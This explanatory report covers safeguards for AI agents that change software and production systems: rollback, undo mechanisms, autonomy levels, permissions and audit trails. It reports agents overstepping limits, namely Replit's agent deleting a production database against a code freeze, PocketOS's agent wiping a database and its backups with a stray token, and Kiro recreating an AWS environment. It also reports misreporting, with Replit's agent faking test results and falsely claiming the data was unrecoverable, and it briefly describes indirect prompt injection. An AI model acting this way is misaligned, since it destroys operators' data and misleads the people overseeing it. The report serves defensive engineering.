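The usual precaution for data is a snapshot, a copy of the whole database at one moment. Restoring a snapshot discards every change made to the database since then. If the shop restored an hour-old snapshot to fix the double charges, it would lose the records of 3.6 million checkouts while the customers' payments still stood, which would be far worse than the double charges.

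Waghmare and Sufi reproduced the problem on a small scale. An agent edited a file, a later edit changed another paragraph, and the researchers undid the agent's edit. Restoring the snapshot erased the later edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

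Databases had the same weakness. An agent created a table, and a new row was then added to it. Undoing this by deleting the table also erased the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent's change, so a check against its earlier state would have passed despite the lost row. The researchers chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results don't show how often such losses happen in practice.

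A more selective method is to record only what a change will alter. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends using fixed scripts for critical tasks such as database updates, instead of leaving the steps to an agent. The script can write an "undo file" containing the original values or the exact steps that would restore them. A team could then restore 50 damaged rows without touching millions of others.

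### Changing a database in compatible steps

Changes to a database's structure need more planning, because the program and the data have to match. Suppose the shop stores order totals in pounds, such as 49.99, and wants to store them in whole pence, such as 4999, to avoid rounding errors. If it converts the data and updates the program in one release, it can't safely roll back the program alone. The old version would read 4999 as £4,999 and might charge the customer that much.

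Engineers avoid this by splitting the change into steps known as expand, migrate and contract:

1. **Expand.** The shop adds an empty column for pence next to the column for pounds. The old program ignores it.
2. **Migrate.** A new version of the program writes each total to both columns, and a background job fills in the pence for older orders. Once the columns agree, another version starts reading the pence but continues to write both.
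3. **Contract.** When no running version needs the pounds, the shop deletes that column.

Until the shop deletes the old column, it can return to the previous version of the program without changing the data back. If it returns to the original version, new orders will lack a figure in pence, but the background job can fill those in later. Deleting the column is hard to undo, so the shop waits until it is confident in the new version and takes a copy first.

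A staged release needs the same compatibility, since the canary and the old version share a database. Maintaining it requires several releases instead of one, and storing everything twice for a period. An agent may put all the steps into a single pull request to finish its task, so the shop needs a rule that the column can be deleted only in a later release.

### The intervening pull request problem

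Rollback also gets harder as a firm makes more changes. Suppose the shop has merged 20 changes since Monday morning, and the payment fix was the fourth. Going back to the last version before the fix would also remove changes 5 to 20, including number 9, which closed a security hole, and number 14, which corrected the tax on children's clothes.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". At 1,000 changes a day, 20 changes take only 29 minutes, and 3,000 would arrive in the three days before the shop noticed the double charges. If one change in 20 is too important to lose, the chance that at least one of the 16 later changes is important is

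1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

With four times as many later changes, it is 96%.

The shop could instead revert only change 4. This works if none of the later changes depends on it. But if change 12 added a setting for the number of retries, the program may not compile without change 4. Even if it compiles, the result is a combination of 19 changes that nobody has run together, so it needs testing like any new release.

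The undo command also has to target the right change. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a contributor made a commit after the agent's. The researchers then ran a command that undoes the latest commit, which undid the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose making more use of feature flags and dynamic configuration, which can immediately switch off one faulty part of the program. They also want AI agents to fix forward by writing and releasing a small patch that repairs the fault and leaves the other changes in place. They give no figures for how often such patches work.

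The obvious objection to an urgent fix is that it is also an untested change. The shop's tests have just missed a fault in this code, and the agent writing the patch may misunderstand the problem in the same way as the agent that caused the fault. There is also pressure to skip checks, because testing prolongs the incident. At the invented rates used earlier for the test gate, skipping it would make a new fault about eight times as likely.

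Going back is also risky if it reopens a security hole or the old program can't read the current data. So fixing forward is sometimes better, but the shop shouldn't have to rush it. If the shop can turn off the retry with a flag, the double charges stop immediately. An agent can then write a version that gives each payment a unique label, and the shop can put it through the normal tests and canary while the retry stays off.

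### Agents that undo their own actions

Researchers have also built undo into the software that runs agents. *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting an agent act and having a person check the result afterwards, on the grounds that people often find results easier to judge than code. This is reasonable only if the person can reject the result.

GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. In the first, a language model writes a reverse operation for each operation, and GoEX tests the pair on a small mock database before using it. This lets other people keep working on the real database but doesn't guarantee that the reverse operation is correct. Alternatively, GoEX can hold the change as an unfinished transaction until the user accepts or cancels it. This guarantees the undo but slows the database down.

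Some actions can be undone only with preparation. For example, GoEX could save a copy of an email before deleting it. No such preparation can undo sending an email, so in that case GoEX can only limit which services the agent may use. Patil and colleagues describe a design but don't measure how often its undo succeeds.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, went further and tested a system whose agents repair cloud services under a rule that a failed action must leave the system no worse. The system measures the severity of a problem as a weighted sum:

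severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

Before acting, the repair agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the changes stay. In another, installing a bad version raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. Neither a single attempt nor a series of attempts can therefore end with a higher severity than it started with.

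This proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. A busy firm would find these conditions hard to meet. STRATUS tries to meet the second by refusing commands it can't reverse or replacing them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult, particularly when an action affects something outside the system.

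The rule also applies only to the severity at the end of each attempt, so customers still experience the severity of 18 or 30 in between. Harm that doesn't raise the severity doesn't trigger the undo. For example, STRATUS would keep the payment fix because it clears an alert and breaks no machines.

On AIOpsLab, a benchmark of staged cloud failures, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems using OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 6 for the best rival agent. It averaged 13.5 minutes per problem, while the rival took less than 4. On ITBench, it solved 9 of 18 problems, but in eight ITBench problems it found that restarting the failing programs cleared the artificial faults. A wrong setting or broken hardware would normally remain after a restart, so this result is weak evidence of how STRATUS would handle real failures.

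STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 AIOpsLab problems when it could retry and undo its failed attempts. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it had a single attempt. This is evidence against applying one urgent fix on top of another without first undoing the one that failed. But the test was small and used a 2024 model, and undoing a change in it didn't remove anyone else's work, which is the risk that concerns Google.

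Later systems build on the same ideas. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its surroundings, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts so the agent can use what it learned. *POLAR* (2026) looks for steps that would reverse a proposed action before it runs, and blocks the action if it isn't reversible enough. *POLAR* also traces STRATUS's approach to the saga, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a long task with one that compensates for it.

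Such systems are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had ways to undo outside effects such as payments. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) classes the evidence for STRATUS as benchmark results. It adds that every report it found of an operations agent in live use came from the company that built the agent, and that nobody had independently replicated the results.

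### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs, without his permission. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) summarises reports that this was a production database and that the agent ignored a code freeze and instructions repeated 11 times in capital letters. The agent also reportedly created 4,000 fictional users and false test results.

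The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the company's checkpoints (saved earlier states) had reversed the deletion. He said the agent had "hallucinated" its answer, and that Replit had since made the agent search the company's documentation to give users more accurate information.

The undo worked in this case, but somebody who believed the agent might never have tried it. In the harm model, a wrong answer like this lengthens the time to restore, and it can make a temporary loss permanent if the backups expire before anyone checks. The shop's engineers therefore need a written and rehearsed recovery procedure that doesn't rely on the agent's account of what is possible, and backups stored where the agent can't delete them.

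## Permissions for agents that act directly on running systems

Premise 5 is that no change reaches production without passing through the controls. Direct actions, such as restarting a server, redirecting traffic or editing a live setting, take effect without tests, reviewers or canaries. The premise holds for these actions only if something between the agent and the machine can block a command.

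A permission is a rule about which accounts may do what, and the system that receives the command enforces it. If the shop's payment service lets the agent's account only read measurements, a command from that account to switch on retries fails, even if the agent reports high confidence that retries would help.

An instruction in the agent's prompt is a much weaker control than a permission limit enforced outside the agent. "Never touch payments" makes the agent less likely to try, but the payment service would still accept the command. *From Assistance to Agency* (2026), a review of agents in software release pipelines, found no system with formally verified agent behaviour or safety constraints that worked independently of the surrounding infrastructure. These systems relied on approval steps, repository permissions and policy checks around the agent for safety, so no other safeguard covered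 a gap in those controls.

These systems relied for safety on approval steps, repository permissions and policy checks around the agent, so if those controls had a gap, no other safeguard covered it.

In 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a faulty credential and tried to fix the problem itself. It used a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the token was meant for a limited function but gave broad powers over the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. With one command, the agent deleted the database and the backups stored beside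 it.

The agent acknowledged afterwards that it had broken the rules in its instructions. Railway later recovered the data and changed its own system. Customers already had 48 hours to cancel deletions made on its website, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway now delays both, which protects customers from faulty scripts as well as agents.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

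About three months before the retail outages that led to the dispute over senior sign-off, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a smaller but more controversial outage. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the machines, settings and data on which a service runs. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

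The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also says no customer contacted the company about the event. According to a Reuters report by Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, the region was in mainland China. Amazon calls the interruption brief, but its statement gives no duration.

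Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon's explanation that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said that its AI tool Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, and that the involvement of AI was a coincidence. The company denies the Financial Times's claim that a second event affected AWS. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published its internal report on the December outage, so outsiders can't check Amazon's account or the Financial Times's.

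The remedy depends on which account is right. If the main fault was Kiro's decision, AWS should block agents from running destructive commands, or have a person approve each one, even when the engineer using the agent is allowed to delete environments herself. If the main fault was the engineer's role (the set of permissions attached to her account), AWS should correct that role and look for others like it. Fixing the roles would also protect against mistakes that people make without AI.

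Amazon is right that the same thing could happen with any tool that has the same permissions, but its argument doesn't account for how likely each user is to misuse them. An engineer who can delete a live service will rarely consider deletion a way to repair it. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but the statements quoted in these reports include no figures.

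By default, Kiro requests authorisation from the engineer who started it, so that request wouldn't have supplied the missing second approval either. After the outage, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access. Amazon doesn't explain whether the second person approves each command or only the access. If only the access, a colleague could approve an engineer's afternoon of work on the live system without knowing that her agent will delete it.

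Neither side disputes that the permissions in use were broad enough to delete the environment. On either account, giving Kiro a separate role without delete permission would have prevented the outage.

### Google's autonomy levels

Google requires such a separation. In the design that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, an agent must not run on its developer's standing credentials. It has an identity of its own and gets access only when a task needs it, which also gives the audit trail a distinct name to record. Google then sets how much the agent may do without a person, using five levels:

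| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approval | Carrying out the action | Directing several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Automated | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Automated | Automated | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Automated | Automated | Person | Automated | Person |
| L3, high | Automated | Automated | Automated | Automated | Person |
| L4, full | Automated | Automated | Automated | Automated | Automated |

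An L1 agent might tell the engineer on call that a new release is probably causing the errors. An L2 agent also prepares the rollback and carries it out once the engineer approves. An L3 agent acts without approval, but only for well-defined actions. An L4 agent handles incidents that no playbook covers. It tries a second remedy if the first fails, reverses actions that make things worse, and continues until the system is stable.

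One agent can work at different levels for different tasks. AI Operator, Google's incident agent, works at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents, though Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define "minor".

Google's public position has changed quickly. In an earlier interview, *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Google engineers said their agents needed human permission before changing anything in production. In January 2026, Google Cloud described a command-line assistant that proposed restarting a program and waited for an engineer to approve. Devineni's *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint* dates the white paper that describes L3 operation to 28 May. The assistant and AI Operator are different tools, so these sources don't show Google giving a single agent more freedom over time.

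### Checks on each requested action

AI Operator sends requests to Actus, a control plane that decides whether to allow each action and carries out the ones it approves. The agent doesn't run commands on Google's machines itself. Actus offers agents a limited set of tools, such as one for moving traffic and one for adding capacity. It turns each request into an exact plan and checks that the action relates to an open incident and doesn't conflict with other work in progress.

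Actus also requires a dry run, which predicts the action's effects without carrying it out. If the risk is high or the system is behaving unusually, Actus lowers an L3 request to L2 and requests an engineer's approval. After the action, it checks whether the remedy worked.

Rate limits restrict how often an agent can act. They matter most when an agent repeats a mistake. Suppose it drains one cluster of servers (removes it from service), sees that the alert is still on, and drains the next. Llamas worries in the interview about an agent that drains every cluster in one go. A limit of one drain every half hour would give an engineer time to notice.

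Engineers also have what Google calls a "Red Button", which can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere. It doesn't reverse what an agent has already done, and a pause may leave a job half finished, so engineers still need a way to restore the system by hand.

@IT's *猶予は5分 Googleは生成AIで障害対応をどう効率化しているか* (2026), a Japanese summary of Google's January post, describes similar limits on the command-line assistant. The assistant chooses from fixed tools labelled by risk instead of writing its own scripts. A separate policy layer can forbid a global restart at peak traffic or require two people to approve an action.

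### Draining a cluster at 3 a.m. and at peak

Suppose the shop uses the same design. It has five server clusters, each of which can handle 400 requests a second, and it spreads traffic evenly among them. One cluster develops a fault and fails 30% of its requests. The agent asks to drain it, which sends its traffic to the other four. The shop lets a drain go ahead at L3 if it leaves the remaining clusters at no more than 80% of capacity. (The numbers and the limit are invented, since Google doesn't publish its own.)

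With n clusters and total traffic T, each remaining cluster receives T / (n − 1) requests a second after the drain.

| Check | 3 a.m., 400 requests a second | Peak, 1,700 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| May this agent request a drain? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there an open incident? | Yes | Yes |
| Is another change to the clusters under way? | No | No |
| Dry run: load on each remaining cluster | 100 a second, or 25% of capacity | 425 a second, or 106% of capacity |
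| Decision | Drain at L3 | Lower to L2 and ask an engineer |

At 3 a.m., the faulty cluster is failing 24 requests a second. Draining it stops those failures and leaves plenty of spare capacity, so the on-call engineer doesn't need to be woken.

At peak, the faulty cluster fails 102 requests a second. Draining it would leave four clusters that can handle 1,600 requests a second between them, so the shop would have to turn away 100 a second, almost as many as are failing now. If one of the overloaded clusters then crashed, the other three would each receive 567 requests a second.

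The engineer might move only half of the faulty cluster's traffic. The other four clusters would then handle 382.5 requests a second each, just within capacity, and failures would fall to 51 a second. A better agent could have proposed this, but an engineer should probably still approve a plan that leaves so little spare capacity.

The check for other changes can matter even at ordinary traffic. At 1,000 requests a second, draining one of five clusters leaves the other four at 62.5% of capacity. If an engineer has already drained one for repairs, draining a second raises the remaining three to 83%, which is over the limit. A dry run that didn't account for the first drain would approve the second.

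These checks might not stop the payment fix. Suppose the shop keeps its time limit and retry setting in a live control panel, and the agent asks to change both. There is an open incident, nobody else is changing the settings, and a dry run that measures capacity and failed checkouts predicts an improvement. The change would pass and start charging some customers twice. The shop can prevent this by giving the agent no tool for changing the retry setting and letting it adjust the time limit only within a set range.

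### What the companies have measured

Google reports that a tool for suggesting an incident's likely cause cut average mitigation time by 10% in an A/B test, and that dashboards gathering relevant evidence cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support. Both tools help people investigate, so the figures don't measure how safely an agent acts alone.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run across "thousands of incidents", but not how many of those it handled at L3, how often it chose the wrong action or how often Actus stopped it. They show one case in which it misdiagnosed the cause and failed to fix the problem. The design is a sensible answer to the known dangers, but outsiders can't tell from what they report how well it works.

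Microsoft's *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes an agent system that repairs the company's Azure network. Before acting, the system checks which customers a mistake would affect, whether other equipment can take over, and whether work elsewhere could make the damage worse. It blocks actions above a set blast radius and passes them to a person.

Malik, who works at Microsoft, reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents of well-understood types without human help. It acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these mistakes visibly affected customers. He gives no incident counts, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence of harmlessness is. If the system handled 200 incidents, for example, it would have made fewer than 10 such mistakes, too few to predict much about the effects of the next 1,000.

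### GitHub's rollout ladder

GitHub recommends a gradual start for agents that work on its platform, where they might label problem reports or post comments. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes four steps:

1. **Report only.** The agent describes what it found and changes nothing.
2. **Staged.** It previews each change it would make, so that people can judge its decisions.
3. **Shadow evaluation.** It makes real changes to a stand-in, such as a separate repository that nobody depends on.
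4. **Direct writes.** It changes the live system.

The staged step tests the agent's judgement, while shadow evaluation tests whether its changes work in practice. For example, a preview may show one sensible comment, but if two copies of the agent run at once, each may post it. The duplicate would show up in the stand-in repository.

Google's levels depend on who approves an action, whereas GitHub's steps depend on where the action takes effect. A firm can use both, for example by first running an agent on a stand-in for the live system, then letting it act on the live system at L2, and later removing the approval step for a few kinds of action.

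Shadow evaluation is harder for an agent that manages servers. A spare repository costs almost nothing, but a realistic test of a drain at peak traffic would need five more clusters and 1,700 simulated requests a second. The shop could test the commands and the agent's permissions on a small copy, but that wouldn't show what happens when four real clusters take on the work of five.

### The cost of narrow permissions

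One objection to restricting permissions is that the agent can't do much. If it has to wake someone before acting, the firm loses the speed that made the agent attractive. Google's engineers say in the interview that a person typically takes three or four minutes to reach a desk after an alert. In the shop's example, a four-minute wait means 5,760 failed requests at 3 a.m. and 24,480 at peak. Serious outages are also often unfamiliar, so nobody has defined a safe action for them in advance.

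The evidence is mixed for the usual reply that an agent handling only routine cases still saves most of the effort because those cases are most of the work. Malik's 90% resolution rate applies only to supported types of incident, and he doesn't say what share of all incidents they make up. If it were 40%, the system would resolve about 36% of all incidents.

Komodor sells an operations agent, and its co-founder says in TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* that the agent can solve about 30% of cases alone. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers mitigated 15.2% of incidents with a rollback and 13.0% with a configuration fix, or 28.2% together. Some of the other remedies may also have been routine, but a rollback is simple only after someone has worked out which release caused the problem. These figures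 suggest that routine cases are a useful share of the work, but they don't show that they are most of it.

Firms also have the least need for a language model in routine work. In a companion post, Malesevic and Heiser, who co-wrote the white paper, write that ordinary automation doesn't need replacing if it already works. If a firm can state exactly when a server needs restarting, a short script can restart it more cheaply and predictably than an agent. An agent is more useful when the remedy is simple but the diagnosis takes judgement, such as when a cluster fails only some of its requests.

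A better reply to the objection is that much of the benefit seems to come from diagnosis, which needs only read permission. Google's dashboards cut mitigation time by 44% with people still making the decisions. On an incident that would otherwise take 50 minutes to mitigate, that saves 22 minutes, compared with the three or four that an agent might save by acting before an engineer arrives. Malik reports a much larger gain at Microsoft, from hours to minutes, but doesn't separate the time saved by faster diagnosis from the time saved by skipping approval.

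Agents still make mistakes in diagnosis, which is a reason to be cautious about giving them wider permissions. Palcuie (2026) draws on his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* and finds Claude extremely good at searching logs but still prone to mistaking correlation for causation. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of operations agents, discusses two studies in which agents carried out a restricted set of actions. It concludes that neither supports broad autonomy in production, because the agents' success depended partly on the restrictions.

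Most firms seem to use AI recommendations but have a person trigger the automation. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals about AI in networking. About 60% worked this way, and 28.5% allowed autonomous actions, up from around 20% in the analyst's earlier surveys.

The shop could reasonably start by letting the agent read nearly all measurements and logs, restart one server at a time, and drain a cluster when the others have spare capacity. The agent would need an engineer's approval for other actions and would have no access to payment settings. Premise 5 would then hold for the agent's own account, but the shop would still have to search its files for old tokens with broader permissions, like the one at PocketOS, and revoke them before the agent finds one.

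## Attribution and the audit trail

If an agent finds an old token and uses it, the payment service logs the name on the token, which may belong to an engineer who left the shop two years ago. The entry correctly records the token, but anyone who assumes the named person used it will question the wrong person. Premise 6 is that records show who did what and why. A firm needs to know this to repair a fault and find other changes with the same cause.

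"Who did it" can mean which process made a change, who authorised it, or who is accountable for it. A maintenance agent running a particular model made the payment fix, and the engineer who owns the payment code authorised it. The shop is accountable to customers for the fix, and within the shop a manager is accountable for the payment service. When a programmer repairs the delivery rule herself, her name on the commit helps establish all three, whereas an agent's name identifies only the process that made the change.

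### Logs, provenance and explanations

The shop's payment log records the time, amount and result of every request, but an engineer may be able to edit it, and the system may overwrite it after a month.

Provenance is information about where something came from. For the checkout program on the shop's servers, it would identify the source commit and the machine that built the program, but not the reason for the change.

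The agent's explanation in its pull request might be true but incomplete. It might say that the provider had slowed down and that a longer wait and a retry would reduce errors, without mentioning the lost confirmations.

An audit trail draws on all three, but it also has to be protected from alteration and complete enough for an outsider to understand. An investigator from the shop's bank who arrives a year later, when half the team has left, should be able to tell what each entry means and what happened between entries without asking an engineer.

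Reconstructing events later is a poor substitute for recording them as they happen. At Google, traces of how people handled an incident are scattered across chat messages, notes and typed commands. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe an AI tool that assembles these traces into a timeline, because doing so by hand is slow and often leaves gaps. The timeline is useful for training and testing agents, but it is an interpretation of whatever evidence survived.

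### A complete record of the payment fix

Suppose the agent proposed the fix on a Monday afternoon and the shop released it to everyone that evening. Three days later the shop learned of the double charges and went back to the old version. A complete record would contain the following.

| Field | Entry for the payment fix | Question it answers | What the shop loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering alert | Monday 14:02, failed checkouts above the limit | What prompted the change? | It can't compare the fix with the problem |
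| Agent identity | The checkout agent's own account, started by alert rule 6 | Which process acted, and who or what started it? | It can't separate the agent's actions from an engineer's |
| Model version | Exact model release and version of the agent's software | Which other changes may share the fault? | It has to search every recent change |
| Instructions | Full prompt, including "reduce failed checkouts" | What was the task? | It can't tell a badly written task from a badly done one |
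| Tool calls | Every command, file and web page, with the replies | What information did the agent have? | It can't tell whether the agent had read about payment labels |
| The change | Pull request 318 and its exact commit | What changed? | It can't match the running program to the approved code |
| Test results | Tests run on that commit, all passed; lost confirmation not tested | What had the shop checked? | It can't tell a missing test from an ignored failure |
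| Approver | The payment code owner, 15:40, for that commit | Who authorised it? | It can't show that anyone with authority agreed |
| Rollout steps | 1% at 16:00, everyone by 18:30 | Who was exposed, and when? | It has to check every order for a second charge |
| Metrics | Failed checkouts fell; charges per checkout not measured | What did the shop know when it went ahead? | It can't tell an ignored warning from a missing measurement |
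| Reversal | Thursday 18:35, old version restored; 2,595 refunds listed | Did the shop undo the harm? | It may refund some customers twice and others never |

These fields don't show who is accountable for the harm. The shop has to decide that in advance by naming an owner for each service, and the record should name whoever owned the service that Monday, because the owner may change later.

Two of the most useful entries record that the shop never tested what happens when a confirmation is lost and never counted charges per checkout. Ordinary logs omit such facts because a test that nobody wrote produces no output.

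The audit trail should also include rejected proposals. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a system at Disney in which agents look for ways that film and television recommendations fail viewers, then propose code changes. Engineers can dismiss a finding, and the system stores what earlier runs proposed and how it turned out. If an engineer at the shop had rejected a payment retry in the spring because of double charges, the reviewer on Monday would have wanted to know.

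But a complete record can harm customers' privacy. The agent's tool calls may include customers' names and addresses, and a trail that nobody can alter keeps that data for as long as the trail exists. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent safety and security, recommends redacting personal data from logs when necessary. The shop could store order numbers in the trail and keep customers' details in a separate database, from which it can delete them.

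### Agents, borrowed credentials and delegation

When an agent runs on an engineer's credentials, the log records its actions under her name. Nobody reading the log can tell whether she deleted a server or the agent did. If the agent deleted it, she can't prove that she didn't, and an engineer who deleted one by mistake can blame the agent.

Google's solution, a separate identity for each agent, answers the first of the three questions but can make the second harder to answer. The log now identifies the checkout agent but no longer shows whose request it was carrying out. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, allows an access token to identify both the program and the person it acts for. The payment service can then log "checkout agent, for the engineer on call".

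Sometimes an alert, rather than an engineer, starts the agent. The authority then comes from whoever approved the rule that lets alerts start it. The record should identify the rule and its version, and the organization should keep old versions, because the rule may have changed by the time someone reviews the record.

Agents also instruct other agents. Suppose a monitoring agent, which can only read measurements, asks a coding agent to add a retry to the checkout. The pull request names the coding agent, so an investigator may spend a day searching its prompt for a mistake that was in the monitoring agent's request. RFC 8693 tokens can list earlier agents in the chain, but the standard requires services to ignore that list when they decide on access. The shop therefore needs its own rule to stop an agent from using another agent's broader permissions. For this request, the rule might allow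 the coding agent to take only actions that both agents are permitted to take.

The original instruction may have come from outside the shop. Qi and colleagues cite research on indirect prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads as data, such as a web page or an email, acts as an instruction. They also mention EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have exposed company data through a specially written email, without the recipient clicking on anything. If a customer's complaint contains a sentence telling the shop's agent to switch off a payment check, the agent's prompt will look normal. Tracing the instruction to its source would require the tool calls and everything the agent read.

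In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents. In it, NIST asks how firms can link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation and record those actions in a log that nobody can secretly alter. The paper proposes a project and invites comments, so it doesn't yet impose any requirements.

### Fifty approvals an hour

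Disney requires a named engineer to promote an agent's finding before anyone acts on it. A name is a good start, but it doesn't show how carefully that person reviewed the change. If the shop's reviewer approves 50 changes an hour, she has at most 72 seconds on average for each. The record correctly shows that she authorised the payment fix, though she may have read only its title.

The review software could record when a reviewer opened the change and how long it stayed on her screen. A very short time, such as four seconds, can show that she didn't read it, but a long time can't show that she did, since she may have been away from her desk. If managers start to judge reviewers by this figure, some will leave the window open. The number of changes she approved that hour is more informative, and she has less reason to manipulate it.

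The workload also affects who is responsible for the result. The approver authorised the fix, but a manager decided that one person should approve 50 changes an hour. If the record names only the approver, she can easily be blamed for the manager's staffing decision.

The record of an approval should also include the exact commit, because the agent may add to the pull request afterwards. If the code owner approved the longer wait at 15:40 and the agent added the retry at 15:45, a record with only "pull request 318 approved" would make it look as if she had approved the retry too.

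### The Linux kernel's label for AI-assisted patches

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Contributors propose code changes, called patches, mostly by email. Each patch includes a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code.

*On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) described the Linux kernel project in August 2025 as relatively insulated from AI tools so far. Within months, the project had a policy, published in the Linux kernel documentation as *AI Coding Assistants*. It forbade AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify where code comes from. The person submitting the patch had to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. In addition to the Signed-off-by line, which recorded who was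 responsible for the patch, the policy asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and the exact model version that had helped to make it.

Levin (2026), in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, added a test of the new Assisted-by line to the script that checks patches. The test only checks for some text, a colon and more text, so a meaningless entry such as "Banana:7" would pass. An AI-written patch with no Assisted-by line would also pass, because the script would have nothing to test.

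By July 2026, the developers were arguing about whether to keep the label. Jeff Layton of Red Hat proposed removing it because many people ignored it, it gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody had explained what the information was for. In the thread *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that he did use it. He wanted to know when someone had used a language model so he could review the patch accordingly, but he didn't care which model. Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes Theodore Ts'o's practical objection that some developers use unreleased models whose names they may not be able to disclose.

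The developers then tried a shorter label, "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated the change and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before accepting patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested in reply that contributors could add what they had used the model for, such as design, code or tests. A reviewer would arguably learn more from that than from the model's name.

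In October, the project's leading maintainers agreed to drop the label. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by the news site LWN, which found the label on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in version 7.3 of the kernel, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew about it but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared criticism.

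A label that most people omit says almost nothing when it is missing. Suppose half of the 18,533 changes had help from AI, which is an invented figure but a cautious one beside that guess, and every label was truthful. Then about 9,266 changes were AI-assisted, and 7,382 of those had no label. Among the 16,649 unlabelled changes, the share with AI help would be

7,382 / 16,649 ≈ 44%

A reviewer who saw no label would lower her estimate from 50% to 44%, hardly enough to change how she reads the patch.

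Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, opposed dropping the label without a replacement. He argued that some contributors have always ignored the kernel's rules, but that a rule still tells people what the project expects. Linus Torvalds, who created and still leads Linux, replied that he expects people to understand their code whatever tools they use. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and now supported removing the label.

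Pinchart has a point about expectations, but a shared expectation is not enough for an audit trail. An investigator trying to find every patch that a faulty model helped write gets little help from a list that may be missing most of them.

The current Linux kernel documentation no longer has a section on the "Assisted-by" label, though it still makes the human submitter fully responsible. Separate guidance on disclosing generated content remains in place, according to Linuxiac, and the maintainers suggested that contributors use a patch's cover letter to say how they made it. Torvalds did this in October, writing in the description of one patch series that an AI assistant had produced the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the text under his direction. His note is much more informative than "Assisted-by: LLM", but a program can't easily search for such notes.

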